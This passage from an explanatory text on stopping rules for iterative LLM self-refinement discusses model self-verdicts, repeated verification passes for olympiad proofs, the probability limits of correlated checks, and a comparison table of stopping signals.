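Another option is to stop when the model reports that its answer needs no changes. *Cycle-of-Thought* (Gautam and Harit, 2026) uses this rule for questions about images of tables, where models often read a value from the wrong row or column. The model first answers the question. It is then prompted to check the row, the column and the cell where they meet, and to write "No further changes" if the answer is perfect. If it writes this, the loop ends. Otherwise it is prompted for a revised answer, and the cycle can repeat up to three times.

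Accuracy rose for every vision model Gautam and Harit tested, mostly in the first one or two cycles. On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 59.0% to 72.0% and the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B from 73.0% to 75.9%. Part of the gain may come from seeing the image a second time. When Gautam and Harit removed the critique and only had Qwen2.5-VL-7B revise its answer, its accuracy on the same test rose from 63.5% to 68.6%. The full method raised it to 72.6%, so revision alone produced more than half of the gain.

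The paper's comparison with voting is less convincing. Voting over three answers lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 73.0% to 53.3%, which the paper attributes to the model repeating the same wrong answer. But if all three answers were the same, the vote would be as accurate as a single answer. A more likely cause is the voting test's different prompt style, which asked for written reasoning, or an error in reading the answers. The printed algorithm also lists the correct answer among its inputs, although none of its steps uses it.

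The verdict is only as reliable as the model's ability to judge its own work. In earlier experiments, the smallest model Mirzaei tested approved every answer it gave, right or wrong, while models prompted to find faults often rejected correct answers. This is probably a favourable case, because a table gives the model something definite to check.

### Requiring several passes in a row

A single verdict can be lucky, so a script can require several before stopping. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, did this for International Mathematical Olympiad proofs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, their method solved five of the six 2025 problems without hints. In the earliest version of the paper, Gemini had needed a general hint, such as to try induction, on two of the five.

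The model writes a solution and then checks it. The script returns the solution once it passes five checks in a row. If a check fails, the model tries to repair the faults and the count starts again. The script gives up after ten failed checks in a row or 30 iterations. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which describes these limits, ran the procedure up to 100 times per problem in parallel, until at least one run returned a solution. No run returned a solution for two of its advanced problems.

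Suppose a check passes a sound proof 90% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time. If five checks are independent, a sound proof passes all five with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and a flawed one with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.002, so five passes are very strong evidence that the proof is sound. But the same model makes every check, and it may overlook the same gap each time. If it misses a particular gap 95% of the time, a proof with that gap passes all five checks with probability 0.77. For the same reason, a third identical answer adds less evidence than the second.

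Running the procedure many times also raises the risk of accepting a flawed proof. If each run has a 1% chance of accepting a flawed proof, and none finds a sound one, then 100 runs have a 63% chance of accepting at least one flawed proof.

Even so, this kind of check tests the derivation, whereas agreement compares only final answers. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro could reach the correct final results on the 2025 olympiad problems, but its derivations often contained errors and gaps. Two such attempts would have agreed on the result and still lost marks. Rounds of checking and repair noticeably improved the proofs.

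### The signals side by side

The costs below are in addition to producing the first answer.

| Signal | What it measures | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds match | Whether the model repeats its answer | At least one more full round | The model repeats a wrong answer |
| Several trial answers match | Whether the answer is steady at this point in the chain | A few tokens per check, which can exceed the saving | Stopping on a placeholder that later reasoning would have corrected |
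| High confidence in a trial answer | The probability the model gives to the answer's tokens | A few tokens per check, and access to token probabilities | The model is confident and wrong |
| Repetitive steps, then confidence and agreement | Whether the reasoning still adds anything new | A small second model and a few trial answers | A useful step resembles the one before it |
| The chain ends by itself | Whether the model finishes within the token limit | None | The limit cuts off a slow but sound solution |
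| Expected gain against cost | Whether another revision is worth its price | Tests for every version, and data from similar tasks | The tests miss a fault, or new tasks behave differently |
| The text barely changes | How similar two versions are | At least two more revisions | A tiny edit reverses the meaning, or the stable text is poor |
| The model's own verdict | Whether the model finds a fault in its answer | One critique per cycle, plus any revisions | The model approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one |
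| Several passes by a checker | Whether repeated checks find a fault in the solution | At least five checks in the olympiad pipeline | Every check misses the same flaw |
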